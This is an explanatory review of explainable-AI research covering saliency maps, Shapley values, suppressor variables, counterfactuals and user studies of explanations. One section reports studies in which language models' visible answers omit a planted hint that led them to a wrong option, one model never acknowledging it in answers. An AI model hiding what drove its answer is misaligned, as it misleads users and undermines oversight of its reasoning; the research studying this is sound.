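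An explanation must be interpretable, and not just by definition, when explaining means getting a particular person to understand how a decision relates to her own circumstances. She then has to be able to understand the features, if necessary after someone tells her what they mean. A lender might reasonably record the same decision as a proof for a verifier, a formula for an auditor and a few sentences for the applicant. Only the sentences have to use features the applicant can understand, but she can't know whether they are true unless someone can trace them back to the formula.

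## Why interpretable features are not enough

The lender may write the applicant a few sentences that mention only features she understands and still fail to explain the decision on her loan. The sentences may describe the model incorrectly, leave out how the features combine, or answer a question she didn't ask.

### Heatmaps from randomised networks

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, can look convincing without depending on anything the model learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the top, and made a new heatmap of the same photograph after each step. A heatmap that hardly changes during this process can't show what the network had learned.

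The plain gradient did change, and so did GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last layer that preserves positions in the image. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards but drops negative values at every ReLU, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

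With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized the weights in several layers. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values, and a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a noisy picture of a bird. Someone judging by eye would probably miss the change.

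In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label, as it might for a network that could recognise digits.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images may explain these failures. If a picture contains only a digit, the correct heatmaps for a trained network and a random one could both show the digit. They therefore made pictures that paired an object from a relevant class, such as an espresso, with one from an irrelevant class, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name the relevant one. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

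This shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the model, but it is less reassuring for ordinary photographs of a single object. Even if the heatmap of a digit is correct for both networks, it is not evidence that the trained network learned anything, because the heatmap would have looked the same if that network had learned nothing.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that included several developers of LRP, gave a second reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that heatmaps of pure noise get nearly ideal results on a common measure of how much a heatmap changes, so the test favours noisy methods. They also pointed out that if the lower layers of a network don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant whatever happens to the layers above, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. In their own tests,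 which blurred parts of the image, guided backpropagation and LRP did better than the gradient methods that pass the randomisation test.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. But the argument about lower layers applies only when those layers keep their trained weights, and guided backpropagation also failed when none of them did.

A more recent paper, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), compares networks that were all trained to tell cats from dogs, but under three different conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. Networks trained under the first condition relied on the watermark. Their score for separating dogs from cats, where 0.5 is guessing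 and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was uninformative.

Heatmaps from five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, still highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. Whether a test photograph had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the relevance they assigned to that area, but whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%.

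Some of that relevance may have been justified, because networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, falling from 0.90 to 0.87. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, which were what changed in the 2018 tests. Still, the result weakens a popular argument for heatmaps, that they can reveal when a classifier relies on a copyright tag, because a heatmap might highlight the tag even if the classifier doesn't rely on it. A developer who sees a highlighted tag should edit it out and run the classifier again.

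### Written reasoning and hidden hints

Language models can explain themselves in words, which are easier to read than a heatmap. Many now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. To test whether these steps include what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. When the model picks B, its reasoning should mention the hint.

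*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Each model produces a long private text, called its thinking, and an answer that the user sees. In 55.4% of cases, only one of the two acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), which used the same questions, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its thinking but in none of its answers. Its users would have read a plausible argument for the wrong option, with no sign that a hint had led to it.

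The exact rates are uncertain, partly because the study of the 10,506 cases counts a model as influenced whenever it gives the hinted wrong answer, which may include mistakes it would have made without the hint. What counts as an acknowledgement is also unclear. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%, and their ratings differed most on hints that appealed to the user's opinion or to consistency.

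*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions the test of searching a model's reasoning for a mention of the hint. A model may mention a hint while checking its final answer even though the hint played no part in the reasoning, so the test can make reasoning look more faithful than it is. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to recall one fact instead of another. If the model then derived its answer from that fact, its written steps would be true but incomplete.

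That distinction is fair, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know why the answer changed. If the hint changed the model's choice, an explanation that doesn't mention it leaves out the one thing the user could have acted on.

### Two models with the same scores

An accurate explanation can also leave out how the features combine. The lender's model, 2a + 3bc, has an interaction between b and c, while another model, 2a + 1.5b + 1.5c, has none. With absent merits set to 0, both give the applicant with all three merits a score of 5 and Shapley values of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so she would receive the same explanation from either model.

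| Applicant | 2a + 3bc | 2a + 1.5b + 1.5c |
|---|---|---|
| All three merits | 5, approved | 5, approved |
| All but the long history | 2, refused | 3.5, approved |
| All but the clean payment record | 2, refused | 3.5, approved |
| All but the steady income | 3, approved | 3, approved |

The second model approves anyone with at least two merits, which is a natural guess for someone who has seen only the list. An applicant who acted on that guess and missed a payment would lose her loan under the actual model.

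Integrated gradients also gives the two models the same scores if the reference is an applicant with no merits. LIME, with all eight patterns weighted equally, gives them the same three weights. Only the intercept differs, at −0.75 for the first model and 0 for the second, and a list of contributing features normally leaves it out. Gradient times input does give the two models different scores. The first model's scores are 2, 3 and 3, but 2a + 3b + 3c − 3 gets the same ones, although it scores an applicant with no merits at −3 instead of 0. Three numbers about one applicant don't determine how a model treats the other seven kinds of applicant.

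### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They consider someone who has a feature's relevance score and must decide between two possibilities, for example that increasing the feature slightly would raise the model's output or that it would lower it. Take any rule for making that decision. Its specificity is its chance of correctly answering "raise", and its sensitivity is its chance of correctly answering "lower", each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives ½ for both. The theorem states that, under certain assumptions, every rule satisfies

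specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule can guarantee more than the coin does. The assumptions concern the method, the data and the model:

- The method's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a baseline. If a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
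- The feature varies continuously around the value in question, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the person is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the input and to follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

The proof uses the freedom the last assumption allows. Suppose income is the only feature, the applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline is an income of 30,000. If the model's output is 5 at both incomes, income gets a score of 0, even if the output is rising or falling steeply at 50,000.

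Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' overall survival. The theorem shows that the values alone can't support this conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

A guarantee that covers every possible model is a demanding standard, so the theorem might matter little in practice. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied one feature at a time, and checked whether the relevance scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

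The theorem still allows several methods. In a linear model, the scores do determine the effect of a change. In other models, the gradient works for very small changes and rerunning the model works for larger ones, though the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features involved. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small influence from ten pixels of a watermark over 90% of the time without false alarms, if the model's output can't change faster than its input. The theorem doesn't apply to the loan model because its features can only be 0 or 1, and eight runs cover every possible input.

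### Features that only remove noise

People often read a list of feature scores as information about the world as well as the model, so a score that is correct for the model can mislead them. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a reading is high for that patient. Age is then a suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions but does not predict the disease on its own.

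In a simple version, the signal is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the noise is 1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones. All four combinations are equally common. The model receives

x₁ = signal + noise (blood pressure, relative to the average)

x₂ = noise (age)

and computes f = x₁ − x₂. The noise cancels, so f equals the signal and every prediction is right. The Shapley values below use the average patient, for whom both features are 0, as the baseline.

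| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | f | Score for blood pressure | Score for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, older | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ill, younger | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy, older | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Healthy, younger | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

For the ill younger patient, the explanation attributes the prediction entirely to age and not to blood pressure. But the sign of her illness is the combination of the two, because her blood pressure is average at an age when it should be lower. Age alone doesn't indicate the disease, since half of the younger patients are ill and so are half of the older ones. Her doctor might still conclude from the explanation that being young is a sign of it.

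In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how a range of methods behave in a more general version of this problem. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and the plain gradient all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Looking only at the highest-scoring features doesn't help, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature. Tests that remove features don't reveal the problem either. Without x₂, the model above would output 0 for half of the patients, so a removal test would correctly find that the model depends on age.

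Haufe and colleagues conclude that a feature should get a score only if it is statistically associated with the target, which is what the model predicts. They regard this as a minimum requirement for most purposes, such as comparing a model with expert knowledge. If a hiring model gives some weight to sex, an auditor may suspect discrimination, but the model might be using sex to remove the influence of sex from another feature, as the medical model does with age. The medical model's average output is the same for older and younger patients, although age has as large a weight as blood pressure.

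One could reply that the scores describe the model correctly and the doctor has mistaken them for facts about the disease. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that explaining the model and explaining the data are both legitimate goals, but they need different Shapley values. Interventional values replace absent features without regard to the remaining ones, while observational values replace them with what is likely given the remaining ones.

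One study compared interventional and observational feature rankings on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, it set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. The second task was to find which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the observational ranking found more of the right genes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar distinction, with interventional values for debugging and conditional (observational) values for measuring what is predictive in the data.

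The distinction is sound, but observational values still give credit to suppressors. For the ill younger patient, blood pressure alone doesn't indicate illness, because a reading of 0 is equally common among ill and healthy patients, and age alone doesn't indicate it either. The two together determine that the patient is ill, so each gets half the credit.

Wilming and colleagues found four methods that do give the suppressor a score of zero, all of which use statistics of the training data. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, this covariance is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models by correcting a local linear fit such as LIME's. The correction requires enough training examples similar to the input.

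Giving age a score of zero can also mislead. Someone told that only blood pressure matters would not expect a mistyped age to change the diagnosis, but it could. Requiring each feature to be associated with the target is also too strict, because it excludes features that are informative only in combination. Suppose two independent conditions each hold half the time, and a label applies when exactly one of them holds. Neither condition alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

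Nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields. At present, the best protection is to state whether a score describes the model or the data.

### Why this outcome and not another?

Suppose an applicant has a steady income and no missed payments but a short credit history. She scores 2, and the lender refuses her. If absent merits count as 0, her Shapley values are 2, 0 and 0, the same as those of the applicant whose only merit was a steady income. These values describe the model accurately and leave out no interaction, but she can't learn from them why the lender refused her.

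Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology and reported that people explain an event relative to another that did not happen. They ask "Why P rather than Q?", where P is called the fact and Q the foil, even if they leave Q unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may be asking why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why Michael didn't open it, and each question needs a different answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives a similar example, in which thirst explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea.

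*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts a rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton for answering such questions. One must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. The applicant's question therefore has several answers:

- If she expected the lender to approve her, the answer is her short credit history.
- If she is comparing herself with her brother, who got a loan without a steady income, the answer is that his history is longer. Her income also sets them apart, but it counts in her favour.
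- If the lender approved an identical application last year, when it used the formula 2a + 1.5b + 1.5c, the answer is that it changed the formula.

The last answer isn't a feature of the applicant, so no method that divides her score among her features could produce it.

In image classification the foil is often another class. *Contrastive Explanation* notes that when a model predicts "crow", people are more likely to ask why it didn't predict "magpie" than why it didn't predict "emu". Suppose the beak, the head and the wing contribute 3, 3 and 2 to the score for "crow", and 3, 3 and −2 to the score for "magpie". A heatmap for "crow" would emphasise the beak and head, which are equally good evidence for a magpie. Subtracting the magpie contributions from the crow contributions leaves 0, 0 and 4, so only the wing favours "crow" over "magpie". Shapley values allow this subtraction, which is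 an easy improvement when someone knows the foil.

Miller's claim that explanations always have this form may be too strong. *Contrastive Explanation* itself links such questions to surprise, and not everyone who wants an explanation is surprised. Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who asks whether sex unduly affects a hiring model, a physician who asks whether a clinical model relies on features without biological relevance, and a developer who wants a list of the features a model uses in order to remove the rest. Of the three, only the developer asks for what most feature-based methods provide.

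### Transparent models that people misread

A lender could avoid choosing among questions by publishing the whole model. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for understanding a model but not sufficient. People still have to reason about what they see, and their success depends on their knowledge and the situation. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people shown a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the feature at its root as the most important, even though it may not be.

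With the loan model, for example, a developer could draw the lender's decisions as a tree that splits first on steady income and then, on both branches, on credit history and missed payments. The tree is small and correct, and every feature in it has a plain name. But someone who assumed that the first split was the most important would choose income, the only feature that never changes a decision.

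Sokol and Vogt's position paper reports no new experiments, so their argument rests on examples like this one and on other people's studies. A program with access to a tree can find the rule that applies to one person, or compare two neighbouring leaves and report the difference, and both results will be true of the model. Sokol and Vogt don't conclude that transparency is useless, but they argue that someone has to do this work, and that a reader without technical training may not be able to.

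### Counterfactuals and interaction terms as repairs

One could reply that a better list would fix these failures, so they don't count against lists of features in general. An interaction term would show how features combine, and a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the outcome, would address the question the applicant asked.

Interaction terms do distinguish the two lenders. For the applicant with all three merits, the first lender's list becomes "steady income 2, long history together with no missed payments 3", and the second's stays at 2, 1.5 and 1.5. If a list includes a term for every combination of merits, it determines the scores of all eight kinds of applicant. But three features already require seven terms, roughly the number of items people can hold in mind at once, according to research that Sokol and Vogt cite. Twenty features require over a million. Limiting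 interactions to pairs shortens the list, but a model with 400 features still has 79,800 pairs, and pairs can't express a term such as 5abc. Interaction terms also don't help the applicant with a short history, whose only nonzero term is still her income.

A counterfactual is more useful to her. "With a credit history of over five years, you would have been approved" states the difference between the fact and the foil. The lender can verify it by running the model once, and after that check it is certain to be true of the model, unlike a heatmap. A counterfactual would also have warned the applicant with all three merits that a single missed payment would lose her the loan.

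However, it covers only that one change. Sokol and Vogt describe counterfactuals as truthful but partial, because each concerns a single case and holds the other features fixed. The statement about credit history doesn't show that income is irrelevant to the decision, or that an applicant who had also missed a payment would need to fix both. Someone could add counterfactuals until the explanation was complete, but for a large model that would again require an exponential number of runs. The lender also has to guess the foil or ask for it.

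Counterfactuals do not solve the problem of suppressors either. For the ill younger patient, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the nearest point at which the diagnosis would change is (−0.5, −0.5). She would have to lower her blood pressure a little and grow older to reach it. Wilming and colleagues show that the nearest counterfactual involves the suppressor whenever the two features are correlated. Acting on such a counterfactual could change the model's output but would not cure the disease.

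Haufe and colleagues consider it irresponsible to use such recommendations to try to change the outcome itself, and note that finding changes that work in the real world generally requires full knowledge of what causes what. This may not matter to the loan applicant, who wants to change the model's decision, but it should matter to the lender. An applicant who waits until her credit history reaches five years will pass the test whether or not she has become more likely to repay.

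## Whether feature explanations help people

Suppose the lender shows the model's score and a list of contributing features to a loan officer, who makes the final decision. The list could be useful to her in four ways:

- She can predict what the model will do with other applicants.
- She notices when the model is wrong.
- She makes better decisions than she would with the score alone.
- She feels that she understands the model.

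None of these guarantees the others. An officer who has worked out the formula 2a + 3bc can predict every decision without knowing which applicants will repay, and an officer who has misread the list may feel just as confident. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that user studies typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they understand and trust it. These measures do not include how well people predict the model's behaviour, which is the most direct test of whether an explanation is complete, in the sense of making such prediction possible.

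### Predicting the model's output

In 2022, Colin and colleagues used forward simulation, a task in which people predict a model's output. As *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, people first saw heatmaps of images together with the model's output, then used heatmaps to predict its output for new images. Heatmaps that scored better on automatic tests of faithfulness did not clearly lead to better predictions, and on some datasets they were associated with worse ones. But the heatmaps came from different methods and also differed in complexity, so the study can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

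Baer and colleagues controlled faithfulness directly. They showed 200 people with university degrees randomly fluctuating curves, each with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The random fluctuations produced bumps of similar size, so people needed help to find the added one, and a heatmap marked a stretch of each curve as important. For one group, the marked stretch exactly matched the location of the added peak or valley. For the other three groups, it was shifted sideways and covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

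| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Results were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, a perfect heatmap, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore matters to people, but developers can't assume that improving it slightly will help anyone understand the model better.

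The 51 people given a perfect heatmap averaged 69.0%, but 23 of them got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others did little better than guess. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to work out that the direction of the bump decided the class. People reading the heatmap of the red sports car faced the same kind of problem. Of the 23 good predictors, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two found no pattern, perhaps because a shape in an abstract curve is hard to put into words.

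The experiment's main weakness is that no group worked without a heatmap, so it can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. It also used no trained model. The researchers generated the curves and the "AI's" decisions from one simple rule, so they knew exactly what the right explanation was, but the task was unlike most real ones.

A smaller experiment tested whether people can tell from a graph how features combine. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) used models that predict bicycle rentals, in which the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. One display had a separate curve for each situation, such as working days and days off. The other had a single main curve for the hour, plus heatmaps for its interactions with other features. Twenty-five people, 13 of whom rated themselves advanced or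 expert in machine learning, used both displays to answer questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They answered correctly 54% of the time with the separate curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The gap was wider among the advanced and expert participants, who scored 65.4% and 30.8%.

The researchers did not balance the order of the displays or the datasets, so practice may account for part of the difference. Even with the better display, people misread the combined effect of "hour" and "working day" nearly half the time, though few features are easier to understand.

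### Noticing a model's mistakes

LIME's developers ran the best-known early experiments on whether explanations help people notice faults. In one, they trained two classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first relied on accidental clues such as message headers and authors' names, and the second was a cleaned-up version. The first was right on 94.0% of messages from the collection it had learned from, compared with 88.6% for the second, but on web pages about the same subjects it was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 69.0%. A developer who tested them only on messages from that collection would have picked the worse classifier. Online workers saw up to six influential words for each of six messages and were asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. They were good at this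 with every explanation method tested, and did best with LIME and a varied selection of messages.

In another experiment, online workers with no training in machine learning deleted the influential words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took each chain of workers less than 11 minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

In the most famous experiment, LIME's developers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

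None of these experiments had a separate group that worked without explanations. The students answered the same questions twice about the same photographs, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The faults were also easy to recognise once someone pointed them out, since a message header clearly has nothing to do with religion.

Heatmaps did far worse when TCAV's developers checked people's readings of them against a known answer. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, some with a caption naming the object written across the picture, then tested the networks on photographs without captions to find out whether they relied on the object or the caption. Fifty online workers then looked at sets of four photographs with heatmaps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of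 the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. TCAV's scores matched the known answer closely, but the developers did not show them to a comparison group, so the experiment doesn't establish that people would have read them correctly.

The results probably differ from those of the husky experiment partly because the explanations looked different. LIME cut the husky photograph into patches and displayed only the influential ones, which were mostly snow. Relevance scores for single pixels can cover both an object and its caption, so the viewer has to judge by eye which matters more.

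### Making better decisions

The largest body of evidence concerns decisions people make with a model's help. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, separate groups of people made choices that were either right or wrong. People given a model's prediction and an explanation did better than people given no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but better than people given only the prediction by just 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that the average person given an explanation would do better than about 54% of people given only the prediction.

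Even this figure may be too high. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias from faults such as unclear assignment to groups or the exclusion of many participants. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, and the 0.05 could easily be chance. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found a small effect that might be zero.

The type of explanation made no reliable difference. Lists of contributing features added 0.11 standard deviations and examples added 0.07, while counterfactuals subtracted 0.02. A counterfactual still gave the refused loan applicant the answer she needed, because she wanted to know how to change a decision, while Haag's participants were judging cases. Haag also left out studies in which people predicted the model's output, so the small effect is not evidence about that ability.

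People's performance seems to depend much more on the model than on its explanation. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of experiments with heatmaps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly influenced people's results, while properties of the explanation had surprisingly little impact. *A Comprehensive Perspective* describes experiments in which explanations of single predictions did not improve performance or trust significantly more than a confidence score did. A feature explanation that helps no more than this single number is hard to justify as an aid to decisions.

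One reason for the small effects is that explanations often contain little that people don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments. Three kinds of explanation all helped people detect deceptive texts, but explanations helped little when people judged the sentiment of a text. In the sentiment task, the paper found that explanations offered hardly any information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected. It suggests first having people do the task without explanations, then choosing explanations that add the information they were missing.

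### Doctors and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations based on named concepts. It used concept bottleneck models, which predict the concepts first and then use them to make the final prediction. In the larger of its two experiments, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack, 14 of them with a model suggesting moves. The concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. One model was right 98.9% of the time in tests, and another, which had learned from cards in a different style, was right 81.3% of the time.

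One group of players saw only the suggested move, and a second also saw the concepts. A third could use sliders to correct a concept and watch the suggestion change, and a fourth had heatmaps as well. The table shows the average share of moves that matched a standard strategy guide.

| What the players had | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
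| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts, sliders and heatmaps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Concepts, sliders and heatmaps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Furby and colleagues conclude that concepts improved accuracy, because players who saw only the move and the concepts did better than those who saw only the move (p = 0.042). But they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction; a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The conclusion is also doubtful because, with the more accurate model, players who had sliders saw the same concepts but did about as well as those who saw no concepts. Each of the eight groups had only about 13 people, so the pattern may be mostly noise.

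The sliders did not improve accuracy significantly, and only 23 of the 52 people who had them used them. Earlier work had found that bottleneck models become more accurate when a program replaces their wrong concepts with the true values. People who moved the sliders also usually made the concepts more accurate, but the model's suggestions mostly did not improve, except with the less accurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues infer that the models weighted concepts differently from people, so a player can understand a concept such as "dealer's first card" and still misjudge how it affects the model's suggestion.

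Their other experiment tested the method with its intended users. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology had to tell melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in ten photographs. All of them had concepts and sliders, and six also had heatmaps. Those with heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time and the others 75.0%, a difference that could be chance with so few people. Since everyone had the concepts, the experiment can't show whether concepts helped.

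### Following a model that is wrong

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong and one could have done better without it. Furby and colleagues saw signs of it among the doctors. On the photographs where they left the sliders alone, the doctors agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only seven of the ten photographs overall. This comparison is weak evidence, because doctors may have used the sliders when the model seemed wrong, and the model may have been right more often on the photographs where they didn't. Over all the photographs, they agreed with it 77.5% of the time, so they must have made some of the same mistakes. But without a group of doctors working without the model, we can't tell how many of those mistakes they would have made anyway.

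*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) had language models write more and less persuasive explanations of predictions. People who read the explanations relied more on the predictions, but their decisions were no more accurate on average and their confidence was no better matched to their accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI with persuasive explanations than with neutral ones or none. Persuasive explanations also slowed people's decisions.

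It may seem odd that people can follow a good model more often without doing better. In this made-up example, a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases:

| | Prediction alone | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 72 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All predictions followed | 82 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

With the explanation, the person follows two more right predictions and two more wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. Accepting every prediction would give 80 correct decisions. To do better than the model, a person has to reject its mistakes, and an explanation that makes every prediction more convincing makes those mistakes harder to reject.

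Feature explanations can lead people to accept wrong predictions because a method such as LIME or SHAP produces a list of features for every prediction, right or wrong. Two loan applicants with the same merits get the same score and the same list, even if one of them later stops paying. A loan officer can catch the mistake only if she has information that the model lacks, such as that the applicant's employer is about to close. If she reads that the applicant has a steady income and a clean record, she may stop looking for such information.

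A list of features can expose a model's mistake when one of them is obviously irrelevant, like the snow behind the husky. But a model can also make mistakes using sensible features, and then a faithful explanation will look sensible too. Unfaithful explanations can also mislead people. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people classified birds with help from an AI. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they knew little about birds.

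Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance. Feedback may explain part of the difference in results, since people can learn when to distrust a model only if they find out when it was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) looked at 74 studies of people working with AI and found that participants learned the outcomes of their decisions in only 10. None compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't. Most experiments may therefore underestimate what people could learn from explanations over months of use. But people also never find out whether many real decisions, such as refusing a loan, were right.

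### Feeling that one understands

Rossberg and colleagues tested whether people think better of an explanation when its features are easier to understand. They used two prediction tasks, whether a customer will leave a telephone company and whether a person smokes. For each task, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on five that were both informative and easy to understand. A program then turned the SHAP scores into sentences.

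Fifty-nine people rated explanations from each kind of model on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher in the task about telephone customers and 0.08 points higher in the task about smokers, but either difference could be due to chance. Another 60 people saw two explanations of the same case side by side and chose the one they understood better. They preferred the one with understandable features about 65% of the time for the customer task and 72% for the smoker task. Side-by-side choices are more sensitive because each person compares the explanations directly, whereas ratings depend heavily on how generous the rater is. Rossberg and colleagues found that stable differences between people accounted for over half of the remaining variation in one task and about 80% in the other.

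Using the understandable features instead of the other five barely reduced accuracy, so there is little reason not to use them. But nobody in the study had to predict anything or find a mistake, so the study shows which explanations people prefer, not whether they understood the model better.

Experts can also identify the features behind a prediction without being sure why the model made it. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows SHAP scores, LIME weights and rules from the same model side by side. They tried it with two visualisation experts and a specialist in weather data, using a model that compares measured ice in clouds with the output of a weather simulation. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving the predictions, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the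 other two were unsure. They found it hard to work out a reason from the important features, partly because the features interact. This is what one would expect if interpretable features are not enough, but the evidence is three people's opinions of a single tool, with no comparison group. All three also strongly agreed that they would use the tool for other data, even though two were unsure whether they understood the prediction.

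In the curve experiment, how well people thought they understood the AI was a poor guide to how well they could predict it. With a perfect heatmap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two worst heatmaps, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were close to chance. Ratings and accuracy were related only when the heatmap was perfect, and even then mainly among people who predicted well. People who did not understand the AI were mostly unaware of it. In the Blackjack experiment, players who saw only the more accurate model's suggested moves rated its explanations 0.74 out of 1 on average, close to the 0.78 from players who also saw its concepts.

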